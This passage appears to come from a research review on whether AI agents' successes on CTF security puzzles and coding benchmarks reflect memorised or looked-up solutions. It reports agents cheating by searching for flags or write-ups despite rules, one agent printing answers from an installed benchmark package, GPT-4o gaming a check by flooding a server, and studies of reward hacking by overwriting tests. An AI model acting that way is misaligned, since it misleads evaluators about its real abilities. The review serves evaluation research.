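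Models that read the entire transcript do better but still miss many cases. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, compared two model judges with human graders on several benchmarks. One task was to find runs in which the agent had improper access to the answer. Both judges had an F1 of 0.50, and the more sensitive one caught 70% of the cases. The definition of improper access was broader than in CTF-ABACUS, so we can't use these numbers to estimate how often Milner and colleagues' judges were wrong, but they are a good reason to repeat the human check on every new set of puzzles.

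Evaluators can also give a judge the intended solution. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes such a system. Its three reviewing models received published write-ups and reference exploits for the Cybench puzzles, while CTF-ABACUS had no reference solutions. An evaluator interested in originality would also want the write-ups, to check whether an agent followed the published method.

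### When agents search for the solution

In late 2025, CAISI reported four cases in which an agent solved a Cybench puzzle by finding its flag or a walkthrough online. GPT-5 accounted for three and o3 for one. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) later found far more cases in a study that gave 22 models web search and 23 Cybench puzzles of medium difficulty, under three versions of the prompt.

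| Prompt | Solved without cheating | Solved with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No rule about cheating | 132 | 78 |
| Rule against searching for the flag or solution | 174 | 30 |
| Detailed rule, with automatic failure for breaking it | 174 | 11 |

The middle row covers 21 models because one model's run failed. "Cheating" here also includes searching the agent's own test machine for the flag, and seven models began doing this only under the strictest prompt.

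With no rule, 37% of the solves involved cheating, whereas Milner and colleagues labelled fewer than 1% of their flags as looked up. The main reason is probably that D-CIPHER has no web search tool of its own. The definitions also differ. Kouremetis and colleagues count any search for the puzzle's solution as cheating, even one that returns nothing, while Milner and colleagues consider only where the flag itself came from.

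Whether a solve counts as genuine depends on the definition used. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried for more than 200 messages to bypass a filter that protected part of a web service. It then searched for the puzzle by name, found a write-up explaining how to bypass the filter, adapted the method and captured the flag. Kouremetis and colleagues count this as cheating. Under the CTF-ABACUS rules, it would be a genuine solve because the agent exploited the target before it saw the flag. Some of the 770 executed attacks could therefore have used a method that the agent looked up.

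An agent may also look up a solution it could have found without help. With no rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 19 puzzles, 11 of them by cheating. Under the first rule it solved 20, all without cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four puzzles by chance, so the rise in clean solves from 8 to 20 is too large to be noise. The model could evidently solve most of these puzzles without searching. But their solutions had been online for years, and the study has no category for recall, so we don't know how many of the 20 clean solves relied on something the model had read in training.

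In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) added web search to D-CIPHER and ran it with three models on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of challenges from 2017 to 2023. The success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 attempts to use existing solutions in the transcripts. The agent copied a flag in 63 of these and used a write-up in 8. One agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contained all the answers, and printed the flag it needed.

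The percentages correspond to 68 and 130 solves out of 540, an increase of 62. Copying could therefore account for nearly the whole gain, although Lee and colleagues don't report how many of the 71 attempts led to a solve. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often agents would search unprompted, because the prompt required the agent's plan to start with a web search. Lee and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that human players also begin by searching for relevant techniques.

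### Live contests as a test

An agent can't look up or recall a solution that nobody has published. Lee and colleagues therefore built CTFusion, a system that enters agents in live contests with new puzzles. All the agents share one team account, and the system submits to the contest only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so the agents don't distort the scoreboard by appearing as several teams. Each agent sees only its own progress.

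The tests covered three models in five contests in July and August 2025, using two agent programs, D-CIPHER and EnIGMA. An agent had up to three attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success.

| Model | NYU CTF Bench | Live contests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 16.9% | 7.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | 5.1% |
| Average | 14.4% | 6.3% |

All three models did more than twice as well on the old puzzles. Lee and colleagues suggest that contamination may have contributed, since many of the old solutions were public before the models' training data ended. But they say they can't separate this effect from a difference in difficulty.

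The researchers measure difficulty only by the weight that the website CTFtime assigns to each contest, based on participation, results and votes. The live contests had an average weight of 39.6, compared with 31.6 for the old ones, so the live puzzles may have been harder, although the researchers call the two sets "broadly comparable". A weight also describes a whole contest, which can include both trivial and nearly impossible puzzles.

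A better comparison would use puzzles that similar shares of human teams solved. The design of *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) would allow this, because human teams and four agents attempted the same challenges.

Either harder puzzles or contamination could explain why the gap is similar for all three models. Harder puzzles would lower every model's score, and contamination could affect all three because each was trained after most of the old solutions had appeared. The study includes no model trained before then for comparison.

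The cost limit may also have widened the gap. On the old benchmark, 45% of failed attempts ended because the agent had spent its $3 budget. An agent that remembers a method can skip much of the exploration, so familiarity with a puzzle helps more when the budget is tight. The added gap would still be an effect of exposure, but its size would depend on the budget.

The 14.4% is the share of puzzles solved within three attempts. Only 5.2% of the individual attempts on the old benchmark succeeded. Scoring by three attempts makes comparisons with other studies difficult, but it doesn't explain the gap, since both sets of puzzles were scored that way.

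The live result also no longer reflects what agents can do. Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, followed contests in the 2025–26 season. At one, Insomni'hack, the winning team used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. The researchers also built an agent that solved twenty challenges from a beginners' contest in under ten minutes, after the organizers had told them language models were not much help.

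A live contest is good evidence that the model had not seen the flag or a write-up of that puzzle, but the model may still have seen the technique. Macaulay and colleagues note that easy and medium cryptography challenges are built on well-known exploits, including weaknesses in RSA. An agent could solve a new small-exponent puzzle, with new numbers and a new story, by using the cube-root trick from the course notes. Only the target would be new in the terms used for comparing strategies.

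### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Lee and colleagues also tried to measure the effect of recall directly. They reran D-CIPHER on the old benchmark, without web search, and added an instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge" and told the agent to rely on its own reasoning. GPT-4.1's solves fell from 26 to 17 of 180, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 23 to 18. The combined total fell by 29%, from 49 to 35 of 360. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the agent's success came from contamination.

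The drop could be chance. If the results under the two prompts were independent, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time without any real effect. But both versions attempted the same puzzles, so the probability depends on how many individual results changed, and the paper gives only the totals. If 14 solves were lost with the instruction and none were gained, the effect is almost certainly real. If 40 were lost and 26 gained, chance remains a plausible explanation.

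Even a real drop would be hard to interpret. A model cannot separate its reasoning from what it learned in pretraining, and taken literally, the instruction forbids it to know what RSA is. Lee and colleagues meant to allow ordinary security knowledge but didn't include that in the instruction. An agent trying to comply might avoid a standard technique or give up earlier, which would lower its score even if it had never seen any of the puzzles.

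Giving the same instruction in live contests would serve as a control, because their solutions can't have been in the model's training text. If the number of solved challenges fell by a similar proportion there, contamination would not explain the drop on the old benchmark.

Kouremetis and colleagues' rules prohibited actions that an auditor can see in the transcript, such as searching for a write-up. This made them easier to interpret than an instruction not to remember something, because an auditor can't tell from a transcript whether a model obeyed that. Solves without cheating went up under Kouremetis and colleagues' rules.

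Even specialists can easily confuse lookup with recall. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the CTFusion results as "71 memorization events detected; 29% success drop after removal". The 71 events were web lookups during the run, so they aren't evidence of memorization. The 29% drop came from a separate experiment without web search, in which the researchers changed the prompt and removed nothing from the model's memory.

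### An earned answer can use a remembered method

Four agents could solve the RSA puzzle by running the same cube-root script. The first might work out the method from the definition of encryption, the second recall it from training, the third read it in the prompt and the fourth find it on a website. CTF-ABACUS would label all four runs genuine solves because each agent got the answer by executing the attack. The transcripts would show where the third and fourth agents found the method, but those of the first two might look identical.

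Something similar happened in one of Lee and colleagues' case studies. The target was a program that lets the user choose which of its functions to run next, including one that prints the flag. With web search, the agent read a general guide to this type of challenge before solving it. Without web search, it inspected the program and solved the challenge in the same way. The record of the first run includes a source for the general approach. In the second run, the agent may have used the same knowledge from training or worked out the attack from the program itself.

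Mohl and colleagues describe a more direct case of recall. Claude Opus 4.6 had to break into a data-viewing application with a known vulnerability. It wrote that the application's built-in secret key was "known to be" a certain word, although neither the prompt nor any tool output had mentioned it. It used the key to forge a login and passed the task. The agent did carry out the attack, but it had apparently recalled the key that the attack depended on. The evidence for recall is not conclusive, because the key was a short word that someone might guess. Two model judges and a human grader all rated the case as ambiguous because they couldn't decide whether using public knowledge in this way was a violation.

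Recalling a default key may not be a problem in a test of ability, since human experts also remember default keys, but the source of the key matters a great deal when claiming that an attack is original.

An attack that departs from the intended solution isn't necessarily original either. In one of CAISI's tests, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw, but it overloaded the server with data instead. CAISI counts this as gaming the scoring system because the agent never used the flaw. Overloading a server is one of the oldest attacks, yet it would look new if compared only with the reference exploit.

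The audits therefore leave open how many of the 770 executed attacks used strategies from training. It could be nearly all of them.

An evaluator could extend the reconstruction by recording where the method first appears, as well as where the flag does. This would mostly mean examining the analysis phase, before the exploit, where Milner and colleagues found that agents' techniques were much more varied. The effective number of techniques was 42 during analysis and 13 during exploitation, when agents mostly wrote and ran a script. Two quite different ideas can end in similar-looking scripts, so the steps that produce the flag often reveal the least about the strategy.

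CTF-ABACUS already creates a candidate label for any action that matches no known technique. People then check the label and align it with an existing standard. Someone looking for new techniques could start with the candidate labels, before alignment makes them look like known techniques.

If the method first appears on a web page that the agent opened, the agent looked it up. If it appears after several failed attempts and uses what they revealed, the agent may have worked it out, although a failure can also lead a model to recall a write-up. If the agent names the method as soon as it reads the puzzle, it may have recognized the puzzle or quickly worked out the answer. To tell which, the evaluator has to change the puzzle or the training data and see whether the agent still finds the method.

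## Changing what the model could have seen

Finding a strategy in the training data doesn't show that the model got it there. The techniques people write about most are often the easiest to work out, so an agent may do well on them without having read about them. Suppose 50 puzzles are easy and 50 are hard, and people have published solutions to 40 of the easy ones and 10 of the hard ones. An agent that has read none of these solutions solves 90% of the easy puzzles and 20% of the hard ones. It will solve 76% of the puzzles with published solutions and 34% of the others, so the solutions will seem to have more than doubled its success rate.

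An experiment can avoid this error by changing what the model could have seen and keeping everything else the same. The most direct way is to train two models on data that differs only in the relevant documents. This is expensive, and only the developer can do it for a closed model, so most evaluators change the task instead, hoping that what the model remembers will no longer help.

Such experiments show whether the model needed a source, but a model may use a source it doesn't need. Suppose a developer trains a twin model without any page that mentions the cube-root trick, and the twin still solves the RSA puzzle. The first model may still have recalled the trick from those pages. That possibility matters less than the twin's result for predicting how a model will do against unfamiliar targets, but it leaves open whether the first model's attack was original.

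### Tasks newer than the training data

If a model does much worse on tasks whose solutions appeared after its training data ended, it may have relied on memory for the older ones.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with 1,507 security flaws that developers had fixed in real software. The agent gets a short description of a flaw and the code from before the fix. It has to write an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one. The table divides the flaws by whether they became public before or after each model's cutoff, the date when its training data ends.

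| Model | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang, Shi and colleagues conclude that contamination had a limited effect. But the newer groups are small, so Claude's 11 successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 21%. GPT-4.1's rate fell by about 40%, but a test of this size would miss even a halving of the true rate about half the time. The results are good evidence against a very large effect of contamination on these 2025 models, but a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

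The main confound is that old and new tasks can differ in difficulty, as they may have in the live CTF contests. Newer tasks will be harder for everyone if the flaws left in a well-tested program are the hard ones. If newer tasks are easier instead, they will hide a real effect of memory.

A newly reported flaw can also be old. The unreported flaws that the researchers found in current software had been in the code for an average of 969 days. A model may therefore have trained on the vulnerable code and on descriptions of many similar flaws, even if nobody had written about a particular flaw before the training cutoff.

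A larger supply of recent tasks would help with the sample size. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that turns public vulnerability data into tests and so far covers 920 flaws from 139 projects. An evaluator could use such a pipeline to collect several hundred flaws from after each model's cutoff and match them to older ones by project, flaw type and length of the required input.

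### Rewriting a puzzle without changing the attack

An evaluator can disguise old tasks instead of finding new ones. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) made 23 variants of each of 16 CTF challenges written in Python. The variants look different but behave the same way, so the same attack works on all of them. Nine models, some in two reasoning modes, attempted every version five times. The table shows average success rates for some versions, each based on 1,040 attempts.

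| Version of the challenge | Solved |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added loops, conditions, functions and comments that do nothing | 64.0% |
| New names and added code | 55.7% |
| Scrambled and compressed by an obfuscation program | 28.4% |

New names made almost no difference, so the models evidently didn't need to recognize the original ones. The larger drops could mean that the models no longer recognized the puzzles, or that code full of useless loops takes longer to read. Of the failed attempts, 97.9% ended because the agent had used up its 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it had submitted three wrong flags. The agents also made about twice as many tool calls on the versions with added code as on the originals, so most of the drop probably comes from the extra work.

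The results also make it unlikely that the models were simply recalling flags. The rewriting doesn't change what the program does, so the flag presumably stays the same, and a model that remembered it could have submitted it no matter how scrambled the code was. But the models solved fewer than half of the scrambled versions, excluding the three easiest challenges, which an agent can solve just by running the program.

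The experiment can't show whether the agents recalled the attack itself, because the attack never changes. In a version of an RSA challenge with renamed variables and added code, DeepSeek V3.2 searched the file for standard functions that convert between text and numbers, which ciphers like RSA need, and then read the lines around them. The agent had apparently seen enough RSA programs to know what to look for despite the new names.

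*Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) formalizes the logic of this design. If a rewrite provably preserves what a program does, the task stays the same, so any change in an agent's success rate must come from how the code is written. But a rewrite can change both whether the agent has seen the code before and how readable it is in general.

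### A control for added difficulty

To separate familiarity from readability, an evaluator can rewrite new tasks in the same way as old ones. If the rewriting only makes code harder to read, it should hurt on both. If it also removes familiar cues, it should hurt more on the old tasks:

effect of familiarity = drop on old tasks − drop on new tasks

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied this control to software repair. They used SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. Their system renames files, functions and classes throughout a project, so that "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". It also reorders definitions, rewrites some code near the bug and rewords the bug report. As control tasks, they used 110 bugs reported after the release of GPT-5.4-mini, the model they tested.

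| Tasks | Solved, original | Solved, rewritten | Change in number of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | +76% |
| Bugs reported after the model's release | 17.3% | 17.3% | +8% |

The formula gives an effect of 11.2 percentage points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the rewriting doesn't make tasks harder and that agents partly rely on having seen these projects before.

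The identical percentages on the control tasks are weaker evidence than they appear. The model lost about a quarter of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. The same proportional loss on the control tasks would have been only four or five of the 19 solved bugs, and chance could hide a drop that small. The researchers also ran the control on only one model. The difference in actions is more convincing, since the agent needed far more extra steps on the old projects than on the new tasks.

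Success on SWE-bench Verified also fell for the other three models, by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The 14.4-point drop was for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Chen and colleagues tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of prior exposure, so it isn't comparable with the other models' drops.

New names alone lowered the models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points here, but had almost no effect in the CTF experiment. The size of the code probably explains the difference. A CTF challenge may be a single short program, which the agent can read from start to finish. In a large project, the agent first has to find the right file, which is easier with familiar names. In one case, an agent with the original names searched for a term from the bug report and soon found the faulty function. With new names, it explored the project at length and took 217 actions instead of 37, but it submitted the same fix.

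### Making the remembered method fail

To test whether a model is repeating a known strategy, the evaluator has to change the puzzle so that the strategy no longer works. In the RSA puzzle with the ciphertext 29, for example, the weakness remains but taking the plain cube root fails. If an agent reports a rounded cube root anyway, it is repeating a method without checking it. An agent that notices the problem and adds 187 before taking the root has at least adapted the method, although it may have read about that step too.

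Researchers have used the same idea outside security. *CATArena* (2025), a set of tournaments for coding agents, changes the rules of familiar games so that memorized openings and standard algorithms stop working. In poker, for example, it removes some cards and reverses the ranking of hands. *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) makes small changes to the conditions of well-known elementary reasoning problems. The tested models' performance fell by more than 50%, and neither extra instructions nor worked examples eliminated the drop. The models date from early 2025, so the size of the drop is out of date.

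A model can fail a changed puzzle without reciting an old answer. It may have treated the change as a typo and answered the question the author seemed to intend. The changed version may also be harder. In the RSA case, finding the message from 29 takes an extra step, so an agent with no memory of either method would also fail more often. A fair test needs a third puzzle that is as hard as the changed one but based on a weakness with no famous solution. This would show how often the agent fails when it has nothing to recite.

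### Withholding information

If an agent answers correctly without the information it should need, it must have got that information from somewhere else. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) gave models a project's name and a bug report, and asked which file contained the bug, without showing them the project's code or a list of its files.

These are the results for o3, which did best on SWE-bench Verified. The last column leaves out bug reports that mention a file path or an import statement, since these can reveal the answer.

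| Source of the bug reports | All reports | Without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 76% | 70% |
| The rest of SWE-bench | 69% | 63% |
| More recent bugs in the same projects | 59% | 50% |
| Other popular Python projects | 55% | 47% |

(The abstract puts the highest score for the other projects at 53%, but the chart shows 55% for o3 and 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

Part of the 70% could come from general knowledge of the projects, because someone who knows a project well can often guess where a bug is. The 50% on recent bugs in the same projects is a rough estimate of how much that knowledge contributes. The other 20 points could come from exposure to the particular bugs and their fixes, or from task selection, since people vetted the reports in SWE-bench Verified and those reports may therefore be clearer. The recent bugs are also an imperfect control. Most appeared after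 SWE-bench's data collection, but some of the models' training data ended well after it, so those models may have seen some of the recent bugs too.

Liang and colleagues also deleted the functions that the official fix had changed and asked models to write them again. Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap with the official code. It reproduced 34.9% of 5-grams on SWE-bench Verified, 18.2% on recent bugs in the same projects and 13.9% on other projects. Some overlap is normal in code, as the last figure shows, so the useful measure is the difference between the figures.

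In another test, the model saw only the code before each changed passage and had to continue it. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of the tasks. But a changed passage can be a single line that any good programmer would write, and the researchers didn't run this test on other projects for comparison.

For a CTF puzzle, the evaluator could give the model the title and story but leave out the numbers and code. If the flag is a random string, producing it would be far stronger evidence of exposure than identifying the correct method, since a title like *Baby Exponent* makes the weakness easy to guess. The evaluator would have to compare the model's guesses with its guesses for unpublished puzzles whose titles reveal just as much.

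### Removing documents from the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without documents on certain biology topics. They wanted to keep the models from learning potentially dangerous facts, and used harmless but related questions to check whether this had worked. Their stronger filter removed the 8.42% of pretraining documents that contained at least two terms from a list.

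The models trained on filtered data did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Their scores on other subjects didn't noticeably change. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them further on up to 305 million tokens about the missing topics, they learned the material much more slowly than models whose developers had tried to suppress it after pretraining. This suggests that the filtered models lacked the facts and weren't just failing to show them.

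The researchers' test had four possible answers to each question, so random guessing should have scored 25%, but always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%. To make the test more reliable, they dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A security test can have the same fault. If the only program in a CTF folder is a decryption script, an agent can pick the right technique without knowing anything about that technique.

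The filtered models could still use the missing facts when a passage in the prompt contained them. Anyone who uses filtering to test for recall therefore has to switch off web access, and should also check whether the prompt or the tools supply the removed information.

The filter also removed far more than the facts in question, which makes it hard to say which documents mattered. If a developer deleted every document about cryptography and the model then failed the RSA puzzle, the cause might be the missing text about the cube-root trick or the missing text about basics such as private exponents. A useful control would delete an equal amount of cryptography text that doesn't mention the trick.

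Deleting too little causes the opposite problem, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed an unusual English construction, as in "a beautiful five days", from a model's training text. The model still learned to accept it, because related constructions remained. Similarly, a model might work out the cube-root trick from a page about a different cipher in which the remainder step also changes nothing.

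### Knowledge and inclination

An agent that doesn't use a technique may not know it, or may know it and prefer something else. Training documents can change both what an agent knows and what it prefers, and a test that measures only whether the agent attacks can't show which one changed.

Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, focused on a model's inclination to reward hack. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by replacing the test that checks a program. The researchers wrote two large sets of documents, one describing a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks and the other a world in which it never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking about equally often, which controls for exposure to the topic, and neither contains examples of it.

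They then continued training several models on one set or the other. The rate of reward hacking in the largest model of an internal series rose from 4.7% to 9.1% with the first set and fell to 3.5% with the second. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. The second-largest model in the internal series showed no increase, and the researchers don't know why.

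One of their tests separates inclination from knowledge especially well. The model had to solve a programming exercise, and the prompt included the grading code, with comments explaining how a solution could overwrite the test. Because every model could see the method, the documents can only have changed how inclined a model was to use it. A model trained on the first set tried to use it in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model trained on neither. These attempts were rare, and realistic post-training practically eliminated them.

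Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the same idea on whole pretraining runs. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, then asked them about situations in which an AI could take an acceptable action or a misaligned one, such as making its successor loyal to itself. Both actions were in the question, so the model didn't have to think of either. The researchers had generated training documents about similar situations for some questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question, but none for the held-out questions.

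| Training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The held-out column matters most because a model could do well on the other questions by remembering what an AI did in a similar story. On the held-out questions, the effect of the documents about well-behaved AI carried over fully, but the effect of the documents about misaligned AI disappeared. The rise from 45% to 51% may therefore only reflect what the model read about those particular situations.

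Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. The model trained with added documents about misaligned AI chose it less often than the one trained on ordinary text, the reverse of their order before post-training. An evaluator who sees only the finished model could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how its pretraining data affected it.

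Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and the main comparison has one model for each kind of data. The reported margins of error cover differences between eight versions of the prompt, but not differences between training runs. Chance variation between runs could explain the rise from 45% to 51%, but it is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 9% and 45%.

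Adding documents has its own confounds. Hu and colleagues noticed that their models became less capable, which can change behavior in unrelated ways. The *research note on negated reward hacking* cites a 2026 finding that models trained on documents that call a belief false can end up believing it. Text that describes an attack to say it doesn't work may therefore still count as exposure.

The evaluator can test a model's knowledge of attacks separately from its preferences by first asking it to explain or carry out a named technique, and then giving it a puzzle that several techniques would solve. If a model trained without cryptography write-ups can take the cube root when asked but factors 187 when free to choose, the missing documents affected its preference. The same experiment could explain why the agents in *CyBiasBench* favour certain attacks, since those preferences might come from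 pretraining or from later practice.

### Tracing an output back to documents

Training a new model for every document in a corpus is impossible, so researchers estimate what would happen. An influence function predicts how the loss on an output would change if one training example were missing. For an output q and a training example z, the formula is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the example's loss responds to a small change in each of the model's parameters, and ∇L(q) shows the same for the output. H describes how the average training loss curves around the model's final parameters, which determines how far they would move. The score is high when parameter changes that make the example easier to predict also make the output easier to predict.

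A model with one parameter, w, is small enough to check by hand. Suppose its training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and its loss on a number z is ½(w − z)². Training sets w to the average, 3. The gradient for each number is w − z, and H is 1. If the output is 7, its gradient is −4, which gives these results:

| Number removed | Influence | Estimated change in loss (influence / 3) | Change after retraining |
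|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | (−4) × (−3) = 12 | +4.0 | +7.1 |
| 1 | (−4) × 2 = −8 | −2.7 | −3.5 |

The estimates have the right sign but are too small, because the formula assumes a tiny change and removing one of three examples is a large one. The formula has more serious problems with language models, because it assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the loss, and developers usually stop earlier. H is also far too large to invert for a model with billions of parameters, so researchers have to approximate it.

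In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied such an approximation to models with up to 52 billion parameters. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning. Ruis and colleagues later traced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters to training documents. Documents that supported a factual answer were among the 500 most influential only 30% to 55% of the time. For reasoning, they found that models draw on procedural knowledge (descriptions of how to do something), according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

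A model that copies a solution needs a document containing it and will fail if the numbers change, whereas a model that has learned a procedure can apply it to new numbers. It may have learned that procedure from hundreds of documents, none of which contains the puzzle. If a few cube-root write-ups dominate the influence scores for an agent's script, that suggests the model recalled the trick. If the influence is spread over many pages about remainders, roots and checking whether a step can be undone, the model may have put the attack together itself. But even a learned procedure can be someone else's strategy, as when a model learns "when the exponent is small, try the root" from course notes.

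Sindlinger and colleagues used controlled training data to test whether influence scores can make this distinction. They chose a property that a model could learn, such as the grammar of "The boy hurt himself" or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They trained one small model on all the text and another without the examples of that property, to confirm that the first model had learned it from those examples. They then checked whether three influence methods ranked the removed examples highly.

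On average, the high-scoring examples were relevant, but they didn't always contain the property. The results varied with the method, the size of the model and the kind of property. The models trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, which is very little by current standards.

They also compared the scores for the correct sentence with those for a nearly identical but incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". Subtracting one set of scores from the other removes the effect of whatever the two sentences share. An evaluator could do the same with a script that takes a cube root and one that takes a square root, so that documents about ordinary Python programming don't crowd out those about the trick.

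Scores for single documents can also miss the combined effect of many documents, which is a problem for popular techniques. If a hundred pages describe the cube-root trick, removing one would change almost nothing, so each page may get a low score even though the model learned the trick from them together.

The best way to check influence scores is to delete the highest-scoring documents and retrain the model. In a 2026 study described by Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues did this for 15 points of grammar. Accuracy fell more when they deleted the most influential sentences that didn't directly show the grammar than when they deleted the same number of random sentences. Outsiders can't do this for a closed model, because both scoring and retraining require the training data.

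### Flaws that nobody had reported

A model can't recall a discovery that nobody has made, so a single confirmed discovery by a model refutes the claim that models only repeat their training text. Wang, Shi and colleagues found 34 previously unknown security flaws while testing agents on CyberGym.

The agents found nine of them by accident while trying to reproduce known flaws. 759 of their inputs also crashed the fixed versions of the programs, and 35 of those still crashed the latest versions. After removing duplicates, the researchers identified nine new flaws. (The introduction gives ten, but only nine is consistent with the total of 34.) Since the agents weren't looking for new flaws, it would be odd to credit them with a new idea.

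The other 25 flaws came from a deliberate search, in which the researchers gave agents the current code of 431 projects and asked them to find any flaw they could. GPT-4.1 produced 16 crashes, which revealed seven new flaws. GPT-5 produced 56 crashes, which revealed 22 new flaws, four of which GPT-4.1 had also found. The agents can't have copied these results from a published solution, although someone may have known about a flaw and kept it private.

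The method was much older. All the flaws involve errors in how a program handles memory, which security researchers have studied for decades. The agents exposed them by feeding programs malformed input, as automated tools have done with random input since at least 1990. The agents read the code first and chose their inputs more selectively, but human experts do that too. These discoveries therefore clearly qualify only as new targets, not as new combinations or new techniques.

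An agent is most likely to have used a more original strategy when it finds a flaw that the standard tools repeatedly missed, because its approach must have differed in some way. It may have combined steps in an unusual way, or simply read a file that nobody else had checked.
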